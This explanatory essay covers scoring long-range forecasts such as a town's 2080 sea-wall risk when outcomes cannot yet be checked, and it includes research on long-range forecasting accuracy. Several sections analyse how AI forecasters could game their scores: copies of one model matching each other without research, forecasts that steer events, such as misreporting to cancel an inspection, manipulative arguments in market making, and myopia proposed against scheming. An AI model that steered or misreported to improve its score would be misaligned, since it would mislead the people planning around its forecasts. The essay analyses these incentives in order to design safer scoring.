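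Karger and colleagues use a small game to show that rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. A forecaster who does no work says 0, one who does a quick search says 100 million, and one who builds a serious model says 500 million. Any of these can be a stable shared answer, because a forecaster who switches while the other two don't loses the prize. But if Anna always builds a serious model, and the others know that somebody does, 500 million becomes the only stable answer. This assumes that everyone who builds a serious model arrives at the same number.

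The assumption fails when one forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose she has read an untranslated survey of the seabed, and it raised her estimate from 10 to 30 percent. If nobody on the other panel will find the survey, she scores best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the survey, there is only about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9⁵⁰) that they all miss it. A large team doesn't help if a contractor has the only copy and won't release it.

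Widely shared errors cause the opposite problem. If both panels rely on the same faulty sea-level model, its error moves both medians together, so no forecaster loses points for it.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tested whether their method makes forecasts less accurate. In early June 2021, they asked people online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The Brier group competed for $100 prizes by forecasting the outcomes, and the reciprocal group competed for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

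Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity. The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
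| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both incentives clearly did better than the lottery. The reciprocal and Brier groups did about equally well on the middle estimate (p = 0.40), and the Brier group did slightly better across all five percentiles (p = 0.03). The two groups also put in similar effort, with median times of 44 and 41 minutes.

This is weaker support for grading a 2080 forecast than it looks. The researchers told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, so participants did not have to work that out from the incentives. The superforecasters they were predicting were competing on Brier scores, which gave that panel its own reason to be right about 30 June. Two panels forecasting 2080 would have only each other to predict.

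The second study did use two panels that predicted each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19, first without any sudden change of policy and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly by how many deaths each would prevent in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 that year.

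Most of these estimates can't be checked because the country did not adopt the policies as described, but the baseline forecasts can be, and they were too low. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by late September, more than even the forecasters' typical 95th percentile of 300,000. The teams' close agreement on policies therefore did not rule out a large error about the pandemic itself.

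After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported something different, by 15 percent on average. Seven people said they departed from their beliefs because their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Three thought they had information that the other team lacked. The theory predicts these temptations, though they seem to have had modest effects on these forecasters.

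AI forecasters could be more vulnerable because two copies of one model have the same training data and tend to make the same mistakes. They could therefore predict each other's forecasts well without researching the coast. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret to stop friends from coordinating, but copies of a model wouldn't need to communicate. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. This use is more cautious because the town could then choose panellists who had already been right about other things.

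### Markets settled by their last report

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which forecasters' private knowledge is less likely to go unused. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier report and add their own. After each report, the market has a small fixed probability of closing. When it closes, the last report is used in place of the outcome. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the others earn more the further they moved the market toward the last report.

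If the market stood at *p*, a forecaster moved it to *q* and the last report was *r*, she earns

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose she moves the market from 0.2 to 0.3. She earns about 0.055 if the last report is 0.35 and loses about 0.026 if the market ends back at 0.2. When she raises her report because of the seabed survey, later forecasters can infer that she knows something and raise theirs, so she no longer has to ignore the survey.

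A forecaster can mislead others because they learn from her report. In an example from the paper, a forecaster believes the probability is 0.49 but announces 0.99, and the next forecaster, who knows almost nothing, follows her. A logarithmic rule that rewards only agreement then gives her −0.055 instead of the −0.693 she would get by being honest, because it scores confident agreement higher than uncertain agreement.

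Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by grading her only against a much later forecaster, after enough people have added their own information to outweigh a false report. How many is enough depends on how much each of them knows. If each later forecaster has a clue that points the right way 70 percent of the time, then by the paper's formula, 45 of them are enough to keep her expectation of the last report within 0.01 of her own belief. If the clues are right only 55 percent of the time, the formula gives 461.

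Clues about 2080 may well be that weak. The proof also assumes that the clues are independent given the outcome, but fifty engineers who all read the same sea-level projection have little more than one clue between them. For the proof to hold, forecasters must also start from the same prior beliefs and update them perfectly.

Forecasters could also all repeat the same number. That is stable too, but everyone after the first forecaster would earn nothing, so honest reporting is more attractive. These results were proved mathematically, and experiments were left to later work.

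*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of the simpler method of running an ordinary prediction market and settling it at its closing price. Such a market is a bubble, because the contracts are worth only what traders will pay for them. One market on whether scientific findings would replicate got 75 percent of them right, and its organizers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The paper points out that this isn't evidence that the method works, since the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

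### Grading each forecast against the next

The town could also ask for a new forecast every year and grade each one by its squared distance from the next. This works if every later forecaster is honest and knows at least as much as the earlier ones. Let *Y* be 1 if the sea overtops the wall before 2080 and 0 otherwise, and let *I*ₜ be everything the forecaster knows in year *t*. Her honest forecast is *p*ₜ = E[*Y* | *I*ₜ]. By the law of iterated expectations,

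E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *I*ₜ] = E[E[*Y* | *I*ₜ₊₁] | *I*ₜ] = E[*Y* | *I*ₜ] = *p*ₜ.

If a forecaster expects next year's forecast to be higher, she should already have raised her own. Suppose engineers will inspect the foundations next spring. They have a 25 percent chance of finding damage, which would raise the forecast to 0.5. If they find none, the forecast will fall to 0.1. The average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2, so 0.2 is both her honest forecast today and her best prediction of next year's forecast.

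Srinivasan and colleagues use the same property in their market, and note that it requires the later forecaster to see the earlier report and believe it. It also requires later forecasters to be unbiased. Suppose a popular projection makes everyone's forecasts 0.1 too high, and this year's forecaster notices. She believes 0.2 but expects next year's forecast to average 0.3, so she does best to report 0.3. If last year's forecaster foresaw this, she had the same reason to report the biased figure. The full bias persists until someone is scored against the outcome itself, which happens only to the forecaster of 2079. Honest reporting would be the best strategy today if everyone were certain that all later forecasters would be honest, but that certainty would have to extend across half a century.

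The chain also rewards forecasters for repeating the previous forecast. In the inspection example, an honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.03, because next year's forecast will move to 0.5 or 0.1. If every forecaster repeated 0.2, every penalty would be zero. Srinivasan and colleagues remove this advantage by paying for improvement on the previous report, but they found that forecasters can exploit a moving reference point. If each report's reference is the report two places later, forecasters can earn an infinite payment by alternating between 0 and 1, because each report completely reverses the previous one and agrees perfectly with its reference. Organizers can prevent this by keeping the gap between a report and its reference secret or varying it at random.

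Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, uses the same device to train a value function. After moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ and receiving reward *r*, the system updates its estimate by

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)],

where α is the learning rate. For the sea wall, we can set γ = 1 and treat the outcome as the only reward. If this year's estimate is 0.2, next year's is 0.5 and α = 0.1, the earlier estimate rises to 0.23. The update treats the later estimate as fixed, like the stop-gradient in Demski's account, so it doesn't pull next year's forecast toward this year's.

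Chained scoring works in chess because a program plays many games to the end. Each result corrects the estimates for the last few positions, and those correct the estimates for earlier positions. Without any endings, the estimates only have to agree with one another. A system that answered 0.9 in every situation would never be corrected, because next year's 0.9 would always match this year's. Chained scoring can still carry new information back to the town's earlier forecasts, but it can't check them against the outcome, because nobody has yet observed the coast in 2080.

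### Checking that forecasts fit together

A forecaster's answers to related questions have to obey the laws of probability, whatever the sea does. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns several of these laws into tests for AI systems. Write F(*P*) for the forecast that *P* will happen. Four of the tests, applied to the town, are:

| Check | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
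| Negation | F(*P*) + F(not *P*) = 1 | If overtopping has probability 0.2, no overtopping must have 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | F(*P*) = F(*Q*) when *P* and *Q* mean the same | "Overtops the wall" and "sends water over the crest" must get the same answer |
| Consequence | F(*P*) ≤ F(*Q*) when *P* implies *Q* | Overtopping before 2060 can't be likelier than overtopping before 2080 |
| And/or | F(*P*) + F(*Q*) = F(*P* or *Q*) + F(*P* and *Q*) | With 0.2 for the wall and 0.3 for the railway flooding, 0.4 for either requires 0.1 for both |

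A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong. If the forecaster gives 0.2 for overtopping and 0.7 for no overtopping, the town knows in 2026 that the two errors add up to at least 0.1. It doesn't know which answer to change, because either raising the first to 0.3 or raising the second to 0.8 would pass the check.

Passing proves much less, since a forecaster that answered 0.5 to every question would satisfy all four conditions. A check on conditional probabilities would catch it, because the probability of both floods must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. But no consistency check would catch a forecaster that computed all its answers from one detailed but mistaken model of the coast, because those answers would be consistent with each other.

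If developers trained a system on these checks alone, it would learn to be coherent rather than accurate. It could also recognize two related questions and calculate one answer from the other, so the town should ask them in separate sessions. The checks are still useful for rejecting bad forecasters, and they work over any time horizon.

### Questions whose answers are already known

Testing on past questions uses real outcomes. Developers take a model whose training data end on a certain date, ask it about later events whose outcomes are now known, and calculate its Brier score. The town can get this score today, but it rates the forecaster, not the 2080 forecast. The town has to assume that a system with a good record on other questions will also do well on this one.

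The test is worthless if the model already has access to the answers. Later information can leak in through a web page that kept its old date after an editor updated it, or through a search tool that returns an article written after the event. The choice of questions can also be a clue, because someone writing them in hindsight is more likely to ask whether a particular wall will fail if it did fail.

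Even a small leak of answers can distort the comparison. Suppose 20 percent of the events in a test happened, and a forecaster with no special knowledge gives each event a probability of 0.2. Its average Brier score is 0.16. A second forecaster has seen the answers to a representative quarter of the questions and gives 0.2 on the rest. It scores 0 on the questions it has seen and 0.12 overall. It looks 25 percent better, but it would have no advantage on a question about the future.

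Developers can also cause a leak without giving the model any later text. If they test fifty versions of a forecaster on the same past questions and keep the best, they are selecting partly for luck on those questions. Testing the chosen version on new questions would show how much of its advantage was real.

Leaks are harder to avoid when testing longer forecasts. A forecast made in 2026 about 2080 looks 54 years ahead. To test that horizon on outcomes known in 2026, developers would need a model trained on nothing written after 1972. Its training data would contain much less text than a current model's, and far less information about the climate, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of how well the town's forecaster performs. In practice, tests of modern language models cover months or a few years, and the town has to extrapolate from those to decades.

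### Predicting what a person will come to believe

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* replaces the outcome with the belief a person settles on after hearing arguments. One model, the market maker, predicts this belief, and another, the adversary, argues against the prediction. The market maker predicts again after seeing each argument, and the process repeats until its predictions stop changing.

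Suppose the market maker predicts that a town councillor will settle on a probability of 0.1. The adversary shows the councillor records of forgotten storms, and she moves to 0.3. The adversary earns a reward for the shift, and the market maker scores poorly. If no further argument would change her mind, the market maker should, after enough training, predict 0.3 from the start. The town can then use that prediction without taking her through the arguments.

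The adversary's reward gives some protection against misleading arguments. If a clever chart would persuade the councillor that the risk is only 0.02, and the market maker predicts 0.02, the adversary can profit by exposing the chart's flaw. The false belief survives only if the adversary can't find a rebuttal the councillor would accept. This is a real danger for a forecast about 2080, because a simple false argument about the sea may be easier to follow than the technical reply. The market maker would then be right to predict 0.02 and would earn full marks.

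Hubinger relies on per-step myopia to stop the adversary from releasing its evidence in small pieces. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, proposes agents that cannot see past information and claims that this prevents long-term scheming and manipulation. Hiding past information does make it harder for an agent to continue a plan from one round to the next. But an agent can show the councillor a misleading chart without remembering earlier rounds, so the councillor could still end up with the wrong probability.

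The six methods leave the town with different weaknesses to guard against:

| Method | What fixes the score | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | The other panel's median | Report the common view and ignore private knowledge |
| Self-resolving market | The last forecaster's report | Mislead later forecasters who have little information of their own |
| Chained scoring | Next year's forecast | Follow a bias that later forecasters will share, or never change the number |
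| Consistency checks | The laws of probability | Give answers that fit together but are wrong |
| Past questions | Outcomes already known to the developers | Use information from after the supposed forecast date |
| Market making | The belief a person settles on | Exploit a false argument that the person won't see refuted |

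## Forecasts that influence what they forecast

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. A published forecast of a bank run can break this condition, because depositors who read that a run is likely may rush to withdraw their money. Suppose that publishing a probability *p* changes the true probability to 0.1 + 0.8*p*. If the forecaster publishes 0.2, the true probability becomes 0.26, so the forecast is too low. Only a forecast of 0.5 stays correct after publication.

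For a forecaster scored on the outcome, 0.5 is also the worst number to publish.

| Published forecast | True probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The forecaster normally controls only the first term of the expected penalty, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Here the true probability *q* also depends on *p*, and substituting 0.1 + 0.8*p* for *q* gives 0.25 − 0.6(*p* − 0.5)², which is lowest when the forecaster publishes 0 or 1. Either forecast is slightly less accurate than 0.5 but makes the bank's fate much easier to predict. Both have the same expected penalty, so the forecaster has no preference between them, although publishing 0 calms the depositors and publishing 1 makes a run very likely.

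Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) illustrates this problem with a machine designed only to predict accurately. If it announces that stocks will rise, they rise. The story also raises the opposite danger, that competing forecasters might profit by causing surprises that only they could foresee.

### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

Researchers call a prediction performative if it affects what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes performatively stable predictions, which no other prediction would beat on the outcomes they produce, from performatively optimal ones, which score best when their influence on outcomes is also counted. In the bank-run example,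 a forecast of 0.5 is stable, and forecasts of 0 and 1 are optimal.

The training determines which kind a developer gets. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 0.2 probability of a run for each of many similar banks, observes that 26 percent suffer runs, and publishes 0.26 next time. If it keeps updating this way, its next forecasts will be 0.308, 0.346 and so on, approaching 0.5. Each update treats the observed frequency as fixed, as a stop-gradient would, so the forecaster gets no credit for changing it. If training does give credit for the change, the forecaster moves toward 0 or 1.

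In the sea wall example, by contrast, a higher forecast lowers the risk because it makes the town build more. Suppose that a forecast of *p*, up to 0.4, leaves a true probability of 0.4 − *p*. The self-consistent forecast is 0.2, with an expected penalty of 0.16. If the forecaster publishes 0.3, the town builds enough to reduce the probability to 0.1, and the expected penalty falls to 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.13. An outcome-scored forecaster does best by reporting three times the risk that will remain. Retraining doesn't help. After publishing 0.3 and observing 0.1, the forecaster would publish 0.1, observe 0.3, and keep alternating. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the world's response is weak enough and the loss function is suitable, but otherwise it may not converge.

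A different proper scoring rule would not solve the problem in general. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards a forecast that isn't self-consistent, even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. For the Brier score on a yes-no question, the paper also proves that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the sea wall example, this limit is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, which equals the gap between the forecast of 0.3 and the resulting probability of 0.1.

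For yes-no questions, specially designed scoring rules can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution as small as desired, but the stakes then vary enormously. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average gap was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

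Self-consistency may also leave the forecaster with a choice. In another bank-run example from the paper, the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all prove correct if published. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 do equally well and 0.6 does worse, so an honest forecaster could still decide whether the bank was likely to survive. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), written with the help of an AI assistant, proposes answering such questions with a set of probabilities rather than a single one. One version treats all the self-fulfilling values equally. When the forecast has no influence, the method gives the usual single number.

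Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can always learn to make calibrated predictions, meaning predictions that match the observed frequencies, however people respond to them. Sometimes the forecaster has to choose at random between two nearby numbers. But a calibrated forecaster can still have the worst possible accuracy. In his example, the true probability is 0.01 above any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 below any higher one. A calibrated forecaster stays close to 0.5 and has an expected squared error of about 0.25, while one that always predicts 0 or always predicts 1 has an error of 0.01. The learning method also needs many rounds of publishing forecasts and observing outcomes, but the town has only one wall and can observe the outcome in 2080 only once.

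Steering can appear even if developers don't deliberately reward it. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model may search for the forecast with the highest expected score, taking into account the effects of publishing it. A model trained only on historical data, which it could not influence, may also start steering once it knows that people will act on its forecasts. Commercial competition could also encourage steering, because customers who choose forecasters by their past accuracy will favour those that influenced events to match their forecasts.

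### What each sea-wall forecaster could gain

A forecaster can gain by influencing an event only if it can still affect the event and the event affects its score. Farquhar and colleagues use the same reasoning to define control incentives.

Sealing the engineers' figure removes any such gain. Without the seal, if the engineers adopt whatever number they read, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 both earn a perfect score, and the forecaster no longer has any reason to investigate the coast.

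With chained scoring, the forecaster can reduce the expected penalty by changing what next year's forecaster learns. In the earlier example, an honest forecast of 0.2 has an expected penalty of 0.03 because an inspection of the foundations will move next year's forecast. Suppose the town will cancel the inspection if today's forecast is below 0.15. If the forecaster reports 0.14, the town cancels the inspection, next year's honest forecast is still 0.2, and the penalty is only 0.06² = 0.0036. Any damage to the foundations then goes undetected and unrepaired.

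| What determines the score | What the forecaster could gain by influencing |
|---|---|
| Whether the sea overtops the wall before 2080 | The town's building plans and anything else that affects the outcome |
| A figure the engineers have already sealed | Nothing |
| The engineers' figure after they read the forecast | The engineers |
| Another panel's median, under reciprocal scoring | The other panel |
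| Next year's forecast | Next year's forecaster and the evidence they will see |

The second row assumes that training doesn't add together scores from different years, since this year's forecast could influence the figure the engineers seal next year.

### Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. A random device occasionally hides the answer, and only hidden answers are scored. People read the rest. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, the oracle then has no incentive to influence the world in which people read its answer, because nothing there affects its score.

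Suppose that without a warning, the town would not raise the wall and the probability of overtopping would be 0.4. The oracle answers 0.4. If the town reads this and raises the wall, the actual probability falls and the answer is no longer correct, but it has still served its purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

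This works best for questions whose outcomes are soon known. If the town asks every day whether the sea will overtop the wall tomorrow, and the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle receives three or four scores a year. Each hidden answer leaves the town without a forecast for one day. For a question about 2080, the oracle gets its first score in 2080, and the town has to plan the wall without the hidden answer.

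Hiding one answer also protects less when the forecast covers a long period. Suppose the device hides the 2026 answer, but the town asks again in 2027, reads the reply and builds a higher wall. The outcome in 2080 now depends on a later answer from the oracle, even though nobody read the one being scored. The town could prevent this only by ignoring the oracle until 2080. With a daily question, the outcome is known before the next answer can affect it.

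*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasure happens only inside the world model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide a real answer. But the answer for 2080 would depend entirely on the system's model of the coast, which might be wrong.

### Forecasts that decide between options

Another approach is to forecast what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates why with a simplified pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one-half, and distancing always prevents them. A high forecast is then wrong because it leads to distancing, which prevents the infections. A low forecast is also wrong, because without distancing there are many infections.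 But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy, publishing a conditional forecast doesn't change which conditional forecast is correct.

The forecaster can still influence which policy people choose. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term "decision markets" for markets in which traders forecast what would happen under different decisions. According to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Othman and Sandholm gave the first formal treatment of these markets in 2010. Hudson describes one of their examples, which fits the sea wall well.

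Suppose a high wall has a 0.5 chance of keeping the town dry until 2080 and a cheap repair has a 0.25 chance. The town will choose the option with the higher forecast, then score the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens. If the forecaster is honest, the town builds the wall and the expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the wall has only a 0.2 chance but reports the repair's chance honestly, the town chooses the repair and the expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.56. The score is better because the repair will probably fail, which makes its result easier to predict. The false forecast about the wall is never scored because the wall is never built.

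Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such manipulation if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that randomizing the decision can prevent it. The town gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option chosen. If repairing the wall had a probability of 0.05 and is chosen, the town multiplies the score by 20. Each option then counts equally toward the expected score, so the forecaster can't gain by changing the odds. But the town would occasionally have to let a lottery choose a plan it believed was bad. Hudson doubts that people can commit to this if the plan is bad enough, and notes that very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of training data.

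Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and rewards each one with its score minus the average score of the others. If they know the same things, steering the town to the easily predicted repair raises all their scores equally and gives none of them an advantage. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without this competition became good at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions. Competition prevented this and reduced manipulation that models had already learned.

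The theory assumes that the forecasters have the same information, and Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to future work. If one forecaster instead has a private survey of the sea wall's old foundations, it can predict the repair better than its rivals, so it has a reason to make the town choose the repair.

A present-tense score avoids the problem of the untested option because the engineers can seal separate figures for the wall and the repair, and the town can score the forecaster on both whatever it decides to build. If the engineers' figure for the wall is 0.5, a forecaster who claims 0.2 incurs a squared error of 0.09 and gains nothing to offset it by changing the town's choice. The score therefore penalizes misrepresenting the wall only relative to the engineers' opinion of it.

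### Influence that nobody rewards

A forecaster can change the coast even if it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose the sealed panel and the forecaster both put the probability of overtopping at 0.7 because they rely on the same faulty sea-level model. Insurers read the forecast and leave, businesses follow, and the town can no longer afford to maintain the wall, which the sea eventually overtops. The forecaster received its score decades earlier and could have been consequence-blind throughout.

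Without an incentive, training doesn't push the forecaster toward whichever number makes the future easiest to predict. The forecaster can still have a large influence, depending on its errors and on how people respond to the forecast. King and Mertens, writing about the ethics of prediction, point out that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signal. After the flood, a forecast of 0.7 would look good, and the town might trust the same sea-level model again.

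Conditional forecasts would help here too, for a different reason. If the forecaster gave separate probabilities for a well-maintained wall and a neglected one, the insurers could see how much of the danger depended on maintenance. They might still leave, but the town would have a clearer reason to keep paying for repairs.

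## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

A panel's score for a forecast about 2080 is of little use if the panellists can't forecast accurately fifty years ahead. Researchers have measured how well people forecast over months and a few years, but have much less evidence about forecasts over decades.

### Why the record is thin

For Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes long-range predictions about its own work, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts have been. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concluded that past forecasts of ten years or more were difficult to learn from.

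Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The town's question could also be too vague, if it doesn't specify whether spray counts as overtopping, or hard to check, if nobody keeps the records until 2080.

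Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Having half of one's predictions come true is a good record for claims made with 50 percent confidence but a poor one for claims made with 90 percent. Muehlhauser seldom found a baseline either, such as the score of a simple rule like "nothing will change", which would show how easy the questions were.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but it had problems of its own. It treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the deep-space antennas that would be operating in 1985, and the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the same antennas were already operating in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results. As far as he could tell, the organizers of the best-known long-range forecasting exercises never went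 back to check the forecasts, so their forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

### From one year to five

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran two projects that avoided most of these faults. In the more recent one, the Good Judgment Project, most questions closed within six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at picking the right side. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

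In his earlier project, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked specialists for probabilities on questions inside and outside their fields, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Muehlhauser reproduces the scores from the 2005 book. Within their fields, experts' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 points for longer ones, mostly of three to five years. They predicted about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and about 13 percent at the longer one. Outside their fields, they did almost as well at the shorter range and equally well or slightly better at the longer one.

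The project's scores declined as forecasts looked further ahead, but Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had expected from the common claim that the project proved expert forecasts fall to chance within five years. The 2005 results included very few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones, so they could not show that longer forecasts were futile.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Some of the project's 25-year questions came due by 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various national borders would change through secession, force or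 negotiation. The researchers counted 15 forecasters as specialists on nuclear weapons and nine as specialists on borders because they had worked professionally on those subjects.

The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rule assigns every country the same probability of change, equal to the frequency observed over the period. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the rule is a hard benchmark to beat.

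| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" rule | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

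Specialists' 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons had half the error of the base-rate rule. On average, they gave a probability of 72 percent to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9 percent to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, specialists were no more accurate than non-specialists at any horizon. Both groups beat the base-rate rule by about a third at five years but by only about a tenth at 25.

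One forecaster's notes from 1997 suggest why forecasters remained skilful at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons over long periods. The forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Weapons programmes take years to build and the rivalries behind them last for decades, so a specialist in 1997 could already see much of what would matter later.

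Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It had few participants, who spent about a minute on each country and could only answer in steps of 0.1, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. They fitted curves to the scores and projected that forecasts about borders would be no better than always answering 50 percent after just over 50 years, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts would still be better than that after a century. However, always answering 50 percent is an easy benchmark to beat, because it scores 0.25 even when change is rare.

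### Slow change and sudden events

Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters to structural engineers. An engineer can't say when a house will suddenly slide down a hill, but can use the slope, the soil and the foundations, which change slowly, to estimate how quickly the risk grows.

The sea wall has the same structure. Nobody can forecast a storm in 2061, but sea level and the condition of the concrete change gradually, and together they determine how often a storm will send water over the crest. If the chance of overtopping is *f* every year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

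1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

An annual risk of 0.4 percent compounds to about 20 percent over the 54 years to 2080. If the annual risk doubles halfway through because the sea has risen, the total is about 28 percent. Most participants in the 25-year study increased their forecasts too little as the period grew longer. The nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to compounding the risk correctly, and they were also the more accurate group.

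This approach works poorly for an event with no gradual build-up that forecasters can observe. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, while non-specialists put it at 13 percent. None was used, so the specialists scored better. A single use in that decade would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 for the ten- and 25-year questions and the non-specialists 0.73.

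Tetlock and colleagues suggest using the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it penalizes false confidence more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose one engineer gives a disaster a probability of 0.01, another gives it 0.1, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are fairly close, at 0.98 and 0.81. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 2.3, so the first engineer's penalty is twice as large.

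### Whether early accuracy shows whom to trust

The town could choose its panel by testing candidates on short-range questions if people who forecast the next three years well also forecast the next eighty well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to find out whether the two skills were linked. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the end of the century. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

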